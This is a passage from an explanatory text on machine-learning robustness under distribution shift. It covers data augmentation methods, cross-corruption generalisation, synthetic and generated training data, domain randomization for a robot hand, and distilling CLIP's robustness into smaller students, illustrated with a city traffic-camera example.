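Huang and colleagues tested this on handwritten 6s and 9s. They trained on upright digits and upside-down copies with the labels swapped, then tested on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. At 45 degrees, training with the copies did worse than ordinary training, both without a penalty and with a penalty on the plain difference in losses. A penalty on differences between outputs also failed to help, as expected, because it pushed the model to treat a 6 and a 9 alike. Only the square-root version beat ordinary training.

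A task with two digits is weak evidence on its own, but DAIR also beat plain augmentation in experiments on answering questions about images and tracking requests in a dialogue. DAIR requires each altered example to be paired with its original. These pairs are easy to get when a developer makes the alterations, but many datasets collected from several sites don't have them.

### Does training on some corruptions protect against others?

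In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted photographs in 16 classes. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed human observers on that distortion, but the benefit often did not carry over to other distortions.

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. Networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once had high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

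A similar test on CIFAR-10-C had a much better result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) left out one corruption at a time and trained on the others. Accuracy on the missing corruption rose from 54% to 90% for impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise and from 82% to 90% for reduced contrast. A likely reason is that two other kinds of noise remained in the training set when impulse noise was missing. But the two tests also used different networks and images, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

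### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether similarity explains such differences. Two kinds of noise can look alike to a person and not to a network, so they measured similarity using a network's internal features. If φ(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for image x, a transformation t has the average effect

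F(t) = average over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest effect of any alteration in a large sample of those the method can produce.

They used the closest alteration because a network may need only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it. A broad augmentation method can therefore prepare a network for several unrelated corruptions.

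Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of 512 augmentation methods, made from every combination of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between the augmentation's distance from the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

Removing only the operations that exactly match the test corruptions may not be enough, because the remaining operations can produce similar effects. AugMix, for instance, contains no blur, but it can overlay shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur.

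To test the methods on less familiar damage, Mintun and colleagues made ten new corruptions that were far from those in ImageNet-C by a related measure. They adjusted the strength so that a standard ResNet-50 found both sets about equally difficult. The table gives the reduction in error compared with that network:

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, a learned mixture of operations | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
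| Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which alters an image's internal representation | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage over the standard network on the new corruptions. AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, although much of that comes from a single type of noise. When that noise and a chequerboard pattern are excluded, AugMix is 3.1 points ahead of the standard network and Patch Gaussian is 0.2 points ahead.

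Five other models that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set, so the new corruptions were not simply harder. Broad augmentation seems to give some general robustness, but much less than its score on a familiar benchmark suggests.

### Trade-offs between frequencies

Some augmentations make a model more robust to one kind of corruption but less robust to others. Yin and colleagues explain many of these trade-offs using Fourier analysis, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as the shift from a bright sky to a dark road, and high frequencies are fine details and sharp edges. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural photograph, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

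Training with noise teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. That helps with noise and hurts with fog:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Matching the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to protect a network from it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and so was mostly low-frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that natural images hold most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns.

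AutoAugment improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) extended this work by adding waves of chosen frequencies to AugMix, which made the model less sensitive across the whole frequency range.

Augmentation remains a leading way to handle image corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports consistent gains from it, but also finds that features robust to noise and fog become scarcer in a network's deeper layers.

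### Targeted augmentation

Developers often know more about a new environment than these general methods use. A wildlife researcher knows, for example, that a new camera will have different trees in view, and that African elephants don't live in Guatemala. The trees are a distraction, but the habitat helps identify the animal, especially when it is blurred or partly hidden.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, build their method on this distinction. A *domain* here is one camera, hospital or microphone. They divide the features of an input into four groups:

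| | Predicts the label in new domains | Does not predict the label in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not depend on the domain** | Object features, such as the animal's shape | Noise, such as the direction the animal faces |
| **Depends on the domain** | Robust domain-dependent features, such as the habitat | Spurious domain-dependent features, such as the position of the trees |

*Generic augmentation*, such as flipping the image, changes only the noise. *Domain-invariant augmentation* randomises everything that depends on the domain, including the habitat. *Targeted augmentation* randomises the spurious domain-dependent features and keeps the robust ones.

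The spurious features cause trouble because the number of training domains is small. If the only two savanna cameras both happen to have a leaning tree in view, a model can use the tree to recognise the savanna. More photographs from the same cameras will show the same tree, so breaking the correlation requires more cameras or altered backgrounds.

Gao and colleagues analyse this in a linear model. Each domain has robust attributes μ_rob and spurious attributes μ_spu, drawn independently with variance τ². The model sees these attributes only through features with added noise of variance σ², and the quantity to predict is

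y = β_obj · x_obj + β_rob · μ_rob + noise.

Let D be the number of training domains, p_dom the number of domain-dependent features, and p_rob the number of those that are robust. Write γ² for τ²/σ², and let

C = τ²γ²‖β_rob‖² / (1 + γ²).

C is the extra squared error that a model makes if it ignores the robust domain-dependent features entirely. With unlimited data from each training domain, the expected error above that of the best possible model is:

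- at least C(1 − D/p_dom) with no augmentation or generic augmentation, if D is less than p_dom
- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are
- at most C times a factor that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough compared with p_rob.

Suppose there are 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and 200 training domains, with γ² = 10. The extra error is at least 0.60C without augmentation, exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, and at most about 0.06C with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation removes the spurious features, so the model has 5 domain-dependent features to learn instead of 505, and 200 domains are enough for that.

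Randomising everything can therefore be worse than not augmenting at all, because it discards the habitat along with the trees. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, however, randomising everything beat ordinary training when there were very few domains, and generic augmentation also helped. Both advantages come from limited data, which the theory doesn't account for.

### Results on cameras, hospitals and microphones

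Gao and colleagues designed one transformation for each of three datasets:

- In iWildCam, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera, but only from cameras that had also recorded that species. This changes the trees and roughly preserves the habitat.
- In Camelyon17, they randomly varied the colours of the two stains that laboratories apply to tissue. This imitates differences between hospitals without distorting the cells, whose appearance is related to the stage of the cancer.
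- In BirdCalls, a set of bird recordings, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region, then varied the sound levels to imitate different microphone settings. Insects and other background sounds still indicate the habitat.

They compared these with generic augmentation and with methods that push a model towards the same internal representation in every domain. The scores below are for domains not used in training. Macro F1 is the average across species of a score that counts both missed animals and false alarms.

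| Dataset | Training domains | Measure | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | Macro F1 | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls | 9 microphones | Macro F1 | 31.8% | 37.8% |

To check whether the habitat mattered, they also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls into recordings from any region. The score fell from 36.5% to 34.7% on iWildCam and from 37.8% to 33.7% on BirdCalls. Training without augmentation scored 30.2% and 27.8%, so most of the gain came from varying the backgrounds, and preserving the habitat added a smaller but useful amount.

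On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also gave effective robustness, while generic augmentation only moved models along the usual line between source and target accuracy.

The large gain on Camelyon17 depends on what it is compared with. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reached 91.8% there with mixup, a generic method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Gao and colleagues, however, list mixup among the methods that sometimes lowered performance.

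The choice of pretrained network may explain part of this disagreement. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Liu, Xu and colleagues got 78.9% from mixup and 85.5% from standard augmentation. With a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, they got 94.4% from mixup and 93.7% from standard augmentation.

Targeted augmentation still helped when the starting model was strong, but by a smaller margin. When Gao and colleagues used it to fine-tune a large CLIP model, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 43.5% to 45.5%. Pretraining had already given the model much of the robustness that smaller models got from the augmentation.

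Hand-designed transformations require expert knowledge and sometimes extra labels, such as the outlines of animals. A generative model can supply some of the variation instead. Other methods alter images without needing a new design for each dataset. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) compares the hand-designed transformations with a method that changes both frequencies and pixels. This method did better than all the hand-designed ones in new domains on four datasets, including the three above. *D-GAP* (2025) also combines frequency and pixel changes, using the model's gradients to guide them. Expert design may become less necessary, although someone still has to check that the automatic changes preserve the label.

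### How many real examples is an augmentation worth?

The city also has to decide whether to spend its money on augmentation or on more photographs. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, express the benefit of augmentation as a number of extra real examples. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, an enlarged relative of CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of examples, with and without augmentation. The exchange rate at n examples is

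v(n) = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(n)) − n.

Here f_aug(n) is the accuracy with augmentation, and f_ref⁻¹ gives the number of examples that ordinary training needs to reach the same accuracy. TrivialAug applies a random operation from a list of 14, along with flips and crops. At 50,000 examples, it was worth about 100,000 more, since ordinary training would have needed about 150,000 to match it.

How much an augmentation helps depends on the size of the dataset. TrivialAug produces widely varied images, but many look unlike anything in the real data. It helped most on small datasets, and its benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips add less variety but produce realistic images, and they remained useful up to about 350,000 examples.

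These figures are for tests on the source distribution. Unrealistic images can help more under a shift. On CIFAR-10-C, the stronger augmentations improved accuracy more than any number of extra source examples would, because the fitted curve for ordinary training levels off below the augmented model's accuracy. For the city, even a million more daytime photographs might help less at night than altered copies of the ones it has.

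Geiping and colleagues suggest two reasons why unrealistic images help. Augmentation widens the range of inputs covered by the training data, so target inputs are more likely to fall within it. It also adds randomness to training, which steers the model towards solutions where small changes in its parameters have little effect on the loss. Such solutions often work better on new data.

Invariance alone does not seem to explain the benefit of augmentation. In experiments with networks built to be exactly invariant to horizontal flips, augmentation could be more valuable than the built-in invariance, especially with small and medium-sized training sets. Training on transformed images also does not guarantee invariance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that networks trained on shifted images can remain very sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

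### Harm to particular classes

An augmentation that raises average accuracy can still make a model worse on some classes. Training on ImageNet usually includes random resized cropping, which cuts out part of an image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that random resized cropping lowered accuracy on about 12% of the classes compared with a fixed central crop, including a drop averaging 22 points on "cassette player".

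The harm from augmentation during pretraining can carry over to a new task. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Adding random crops to the pretraining reduced accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%, a drop that a developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss.

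Some of the reported harm on ImageNet is an artifact of the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class but have only one official label. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, re-scored the models with labels that allow several correct answers. For the 50 worst-affected classes, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points.

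The remaining harm often comes from crops that change the correct label. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The model learns to label wheels as cars, and its accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. The city would have the same problem if it cropped a photograph of a pedestrian to show only empty road and kept the label "pedestrian".

Balestriero and colleagues tried applying the augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, but accuracy on the other classes still fell, because leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help if the model is still learning from cropped cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops on classes that the model had begun to predict too often, such as "car". Average accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5 points.

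## Can generated data stand in for missing data?

Image generators can now produce a picture of a pedestrian crossing at night, so the city could try to make the photographs it lacks. But a generator varies its pictures by recombining patterns from its training data, and a simulator varies them using equations and settings that its developers chose. Neither contains any information about this city's streets at night unless somebody supplies it.

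The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise for trained generators. Let Q be any fact about the target setting, D the generator's training data and G the images it produces. If Q can affect the images only through D, then

I(Q; G) ≤ I(Q; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A developer who writes "orange street lamps" in the prompt adds a fact, but it comes from the developer. Generated images can still be useful within this limit, because they may present the information in a form that is easier to learn from.

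*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) distinguishes between methods that learn a dataset's distribution, methods that alter individual examples, and methods that sample from a large pretrained model. If the city used the first kind of method on its daytime photographs alone, it would generate more daytime photographs.

### Domain randomization

A simulator lets developers vary the conditions directly. *Domain randomization* trains a model in many versions of a simulation, each with different settings, in the hope that their range will include the real world. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used it at OpenAI to train a robot hand to manipulate the puzzle. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the neural networks only had to locate the cube and move the fingers. One network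 estimated the state of the cube from three camera images, and another controlled the hand. Both trained entirely in simulation, where the researchers varied:

- the physics, such as the cube's size and mass, friction and gravity
- the robot, such as delays before it moves, slack in its motors and noise in its sensors
- the images, such as lighting, camera angle, materials and background texture.

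Narrow ranges may leave out the real world, and wide ones can make the task too hard to learn from scratch. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, therefore widens the ranges as the network improves. The simulator draws each setting at random between a lower limit L and an upper limit H, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick one setting, fix it at one of its limits, and draw all the others from their ranges.
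2. Test the network in the resulting simulation and record its score.
3. After enough tests at that limit, average the scores. If the average is high, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is low, move the limit inwards.

Between tests, the network trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges. For the control network, each range began as a single value based on measurements of the real robot. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

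To test the hand, the researchers gave it a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube. The scramble took 43 steps, each a turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube. Each network had ten trials. The table gives the width of the ranges as the average of log(H − L) over all settings:

| Training | Width of ranges | Average steps completed | Finished half the scramble | Finished the scramble |
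|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | −0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same network, face angles from cameras | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The typical range was about 1.8 times as wide in the third row as in the second. But the third row's network also had far more training, so these results do not isolate the effect of wider ranges.

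A simpler task gives a fairer comparison. The robot hand had to turn a block to a requested orientation up to 50 times in a row, and two networks had the same amount of training. In simulation, the network with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real robot, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 respectively, a difference that could not be predicted from the simulation scores.

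Randomization mattered even more for the vision network. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The control network had a memory, and it apparently learned to identify its conditions and adapt to them rather than use one behaviour for every cube. In simulation, the time it took per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 seconds over the course of a run. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then recovered. A simple classifier that used only the memory correctly predicted whether the cube was larger than average more than 80% of the time. Adapting in this way is harder for a model given a single photograph.

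The researchers also had some knowledge of the real robot. They adjusted the simulated hand until its joints moved like those of the real one, which improved performance considerably. For the city, a few light-meter readings from its streets could likewise help set the ranges without any labelled photographs.

*SynGallery* (2026) shows that a simulation built from real images can now provide better training data than the real images. It places catalogue photographs of paintings in a virtual gallery and renders them from several viewpoints. With 12,403 training images, replacing all the real photographs with renders raised a recognition score from 67.2 to 73.5. A model trained on 24,490 renders also recognised paintings better than one trained on about 397,000 real images. It did worse when the test included other objects, such as statues, because the renders contained none. The method works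 because the paintings are known and only the viewpoints and surroundings are missing.

### Editing images with a diffusion model

Many scenes are too complicated to simulate by hand. A *diffusion model* learns to produce images by removing noise. Its training data consist of images x₀ with random noise ε mixed in:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε.

As the step t increases, a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image gradually disappears. The model learns to predict the noise at each step. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a text prompt, until a new image appears.

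SDEdit uses the same model to alter an existing image:

1. Choose a strength γ between 0 and 1.
2. Add the amount of noise that belongs to that fraction of the way through the process.
3. Remove the noise step by step, as in ordinary generation.

If a is 0.25 at the chosen step, the original image still contributes half its amplitude, which is usually enough to preserve the layout. The city could use this with a prompt such as "a street at night" to turn daytime photographs into night ones. A low strength may leave the result looking like day, while a high strength may remove a pedestrian without changing the label.

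In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) passed real images through SDEdit, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on the results. When the task was to tell aircraft models apart, accuracy was lower than with the unaltered photographs at every edit strength they tried. At strengths of 0.6 and above, the edits could corrupt the engines and wheels that distinguish one aircraft model from another. For the broader classes of ImageNet, accuracy hardly fell until the strength reached 0.5, since a cat is still recognisable when its whiskers are distorted.

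### Combinations the generator has not seen

A generator can also reproduce the gaps in its training data. In the crossing example at the start, every pedestrian appeared at night, so a generator trained on those photographs might produce a night scene whenever the prompt mentions a pedestrian.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested three generators on photographs of faces described by three features, each with two values. The researchers asked each generator for a combination that differed in two features from anything in the training set. The real photograph most similar to the generated one had the requested combination in only 21% to 31% of cases.

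*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) considers a training set that includes blond men, and women with other hair colours, but no blond women. An ordinary diffusion model learns the association between hair colour and gender. The paper's method, CoInD, adds a training penalty that makes the model treat the two as separate components. The model can then generate blond women, and classifiers trained on its images were more robust than those trained on images from ordinary diffusion models. The improvement depends on the assumption that the components combine independently.

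### Medical images from new hospitals

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested generated images on three medical tasks. They trained a diffusion model on labelled images and any available unlabelled ones, then used it to generate images with a given diagnosis and, in some experiments, from a given hospital or patient group. They represented the groups equally in the generated set but kept each disease at its original frequency. They then trained a classifier on the real and generated images together.

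| Task | Generator's training images | New setting | Change from the baseline in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Three training hospitals | Another hospital | Accuracy up 48.5%, with colour augmentation |
| Diagnosing five conditions from chest X-rays | One public collection | A different public collection | Average AUC up 5.2% |
| Recognising high-risk skin conditions | Labelled US images, plus unlabelled images from all three sites | Australia | Sensitivity up 63.5% |

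The percentages are relative to the baseline's score. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects.

The large gain on tissue slides came mostly from colour augmentation. Generated images improved accuracy by only 3.2% over colour augmentation alone. As with the hand-designed stain changes in the previous section, most of the benefit came from knowing that slide colour varies between hospitals.

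The generator in the skin study had seen unlabelled images from the Australian site, so the result does not test the method without target data. For this experiment, the researchers also kept at most 100 training examples from one sex, which was common in the Australian data, so generated images could correct a shortage that the researchers had created. Even so, the study shows what a city with plenty of unlabelled night photographs might gain.

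The chest X-ray result is the most relevant to a developer with no target data, because the generator was trained without any. The improvement was larger on the new collection than on held-out images from the original one, but still modest. Labels were defined separately for the two collections, so the collections differed by more than a covariate shift. Ktena and colleagues recommend using generated images to supplement further data collection, and warn that a biased generator can make a classifier's errors worse.

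### Retrieving images instead of generating them

If a generator's useful variation comes from its training images, a developer could search those images directly instead of generating new ones. Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a two-billion-image version of the LAION collection. For each of five classification tasks, they made one training set by generating images of the classes and another by searching LAION-2B for captions or images that matched the class names. They filtered both sets the same way and fine-tuned CLIP separately on each.

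On the aircraft task, they then trained a simple classifier on the model's features, with these results:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Retrieved images did as well as generated ones or better on all five tasks, and on ImageNet the generated images sometimes reduced accuracy. Generated images helped most on the aircraft task, but even there it took 500,000 of them to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set made the model worse than using the retrieved set alone.

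Errors in content contributed to the gap, as well as flaws in texture. In the SDEdit experiment, photographs edited at a strength of 0.5 had many of the generator's visual flaws but kept the correct engines, and they were much better training data than fully generated images.

Geng and colleagues did not test robustness to a shift. Retrieval is also possible only when the generator's training data are available. If those data are private, the generator may be the only way to use them. Otherwise, the city should search for real night photographs first.

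### Have better generators closed the gap?

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, used 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training images of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as a prompt. Newer generators produce more convincing pictures, but classifiers trained on those pictures tended to be less accurate on real photographs.

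The same happened with models trained to locate objects. Their score on a standard precision measure was 20.2 when trained on real images, 11.9 when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 when trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025).

The main problem was lack of variety. Many newer generators produce a narrow range of attractive, typical images from a short prompt. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognise these images easily, but a classifier trained on the generated images does not see enough variety to recognise real photographs. Detailed captions restored some of the variety, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by describing real images, and a developer would not have real images of a missing condition.

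Captions did little to improve fine texture. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, and the compression itself loses detail. Compressing and restoring real photographs before training reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%. For classifiers that saw only the fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

Training on generated images introduces its own covariate shift. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that networks can easily tell real photographs from generated ones that look real to people, and suggests that the two sets have mostly separate supports. A model could in principle do well on generated images and badly on real ones, and a test on generated images would not reveal the problem. In normal training, though, error on generated images was at least a rough guide to error on real ones.

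*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a more favourable result for robustness. Classifiers trained on selected generated images beat models trained on the real ImageNet photographs by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The likely reason is that the image generator's web training data included drawings and paintings, which also explain much of CLIP's accuracy on these sets. This doesn't contradict the retrieval result, because the comparison was with models trained on ImageNet, not on drawings retrieved from the web. A later section covers other methods, which use a teacher model to decide which images to generate.

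### Generated rows for tables

For a table of sensor readings, there may be no large public collection to search and no pretrained generator to borrow from. The usual approach is to fit a generator to the existing rows, with the aim of matching their distribution as closely as possible. Under covariate shift, this aim is part of the problem. If a perfect generator supplies a share r of the training rows, their overall distribution is

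(1 − r)P_S + rP_S = P_S.

The table gets longer, but old conditions are as common as before and any spurious correlations are still there.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes IGDPR, a method that steers the generator away from copying the training data faithfully. IGDPR first groups the training rows by features that describe their setting, such as a machine's operating conditions. An encoder then compresses each row into 16 numbers, z, from which one small network predicts the label and another estimates how crowded that region of the data is. The training loss includes a penalty on the variance of the prediction loss across groups, which favours encodings that work equally well in every group. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.08. If all three have a loss of 0.4, the average is the same but the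 variance is zero.

A diffusion model learns to generate new values of z. At each denoising step, IGDPR estimates the finished z and calculates a reward for the desired label y:

R = −(prediction loss for y) − μ · (crowding) + log p(decoded row).

It then nudges z in the direction that increases R. The first term favours rows that clearly fit the label, the second favours sparse regions, and the third favours rows that look realistic. Realism here means similarity to the training data, so this third term limits how far the new rows can move from the source.

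The last stage assigns weights. IGDPR sorts the real and generated rows into clusters and gives cluster k the weight

α_k = 1 / [(task loss + invariance loss)^β · (density)^γ],

which it divides equally among the cluster's rows. Here β and γ set the strength of each factor. Suppose both are 1. A cluster with a combined loss of 0.2 and a density of 2 has a weight of 2.5, and one with a loss of 0.8 and a density of 1 has a weight of 1.25. If the first has 500 rows and the second has 100, each row in the second counts 2.5 times as much. Weighting whole clusters makes the result less sensitive to noise in individual rows.

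Cao and colleagues tested IGDPR on four industrial datasets. TabDDPM in the table is a standard diffusion model for tabular data, here with the same cluster weights:

| Dataset and measure | Real data only | TabDDPM | IGDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing gas sensors, accuracy | 64.8% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Truck faults, macro F1 | 87.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Train compressor, root-mean-square error | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.480 |
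| Simulated jet engines, root-mean-square error | 45.49 | 45.32 | 45.22 |

The gas-sensor result is the most convincing. The model was trained on five early batches of readings and tested on five later ones. Its gain of 4.3 points is far larger than the variation between runs, about half a point. Steered generation without the cluster weights reached 68.0%, and the weights without generation reached 66.2%, so most of the gain came from the generated rows. One standard method of importance weighting reduced accuracy to 44.1%.

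The regression results are much weaker. On jet engines, the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs. In a later experiment on the same dataset, errors are about 108 instead of 45, with no explanation. On the train compressor, the variation between runs in a later experiment was 0.029, about the size of the improvement.

IGDPR assumes that P(y | x) stays the same, that developers can identify the features describing each setting, and that differences between past groups resemble the coming shift. Its theoretical guarantee also requires the weights to be close to P_T(x)/P_S(x). The formula for α_k doesn't depend on the target distribution, so there is no general reason to expect the weights to be close to that ratio.

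Yang and colleagues create what they call synthetic environments by reweighting the existing training data rather than generating new rows. The weights depend on the model's own predictions. For example, an environment might keep only rows with a prediction below some threshold. Training then penalizes the model when its average squared error changes with the threshold. The method requires no information about operating conditions or sites, but it assumes that the label equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. Like importance weighting, it protects only against shifts within the support of the training data.

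## How much of a teacher's robustness does a student inherit?

The city could use a model that has already learned from some night photographs, instead of making the ones it lacks. A large model such as CLIP may recognise pedestrians at night, but it may also be too big and slow to run inside a roadside camera, so the city could distil it into a smaller student. The student often performs nearly as well as its teacher on inputs like those the student trained on, but falls further behind on shifted ones.

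### The distillation objective

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the standard form of distillation in 2015. Write g(x) for the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each class for input x, and f(x) for the student's. If the correct label is y, the student's loss is

(1 − λ) · CE(y, f(x)) + λ · KL(g(x) ‖ f(x)).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is large when the student gives the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of matching the label and matching the teacher.

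Developers usually soften both sets of probabilities first. With a temperature of 4, they raise each probability to the power ¼ and rescale the results to add up to one. If the teacher gives "pedestrian" 0.90, "cyclist" 0.09 and "road sign" 0.01, the softened values are 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. The student can learn from these values that this pedestrian looks more like a cyclist than like a road sign, which it could not learn from the label alone.

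Training minimises the student's average loss over the available inputs, which usually come from the source distribution. If they are all daytime photographs, the loss does not penalise the student for differing from the teacher on night-time photographs.

### How disagreement limits the student

Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two models disagree. The student's error therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates of these two events. On the target distribution T,

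err_T(f) ≤ err_T(g) + P_T(f and g disagree).

Suppose the teacher has an error rate of 12% at night, and the student disagrees with it on 4% of daytime frames and 30% of night frames. The student's error rate at night is then at most 12% + 30% = 42%. Using the daytime disagreement instead would give an incorrect limit of 16%.

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the student's error at night is also at least 30% − 12% = 18%, which is higher than the teacher's 12%.

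The city can measure disagreement without labels by running both models on the same night frames. Without any night frames, it can't measure either term of the bound.

### Distilling CLIP into a smaller network

The main positive result comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*. They distilled a large CLIP model, ViT-L, into smaller networks using only ImageNet's training images. The table gives the accuracy of the teacher and of a mid-sized student, ViT-B:

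| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L (teacher) | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B, no distillation | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| ViT-B, plain distillation | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| ViT-B, discrete adversarial distillation | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |

The teacher and the undistilled ViT-B are equally accurate on ImageNet, so the large differences between them on the other test sets are differences in robustness. Plain distillation closed about a quarter of the gap on ImageNet-R and a sixth on ImageNet-Sketch, although it added no drawings to the training set. It made the student slightly worse on ImageNet-A.

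The bound also gives a minimum for how often the teacher and student disagree. On ImageNet-R, the teacher is wrong on 12.3% of the images and the student trained with plain distillation is wrong on 48.5%, so they must disagree on at least 36.2%.

*Discrete adversarial distillation*, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, gives the student more varied images on which to imitate the teacher. It uses a VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into entries from a learned codebook and then rebuilds it. The steps are:

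1. Pass a training image through the VQGAN.
2. Make the small change to the image that most increases the teacher's classification loss. The result is called an adversarial example.
3. Pass the changed image through the VQGAN again, which turns the pixel-level change into a more natural variation.
4. Keep the new image only if the teacher still classifies it correctly.
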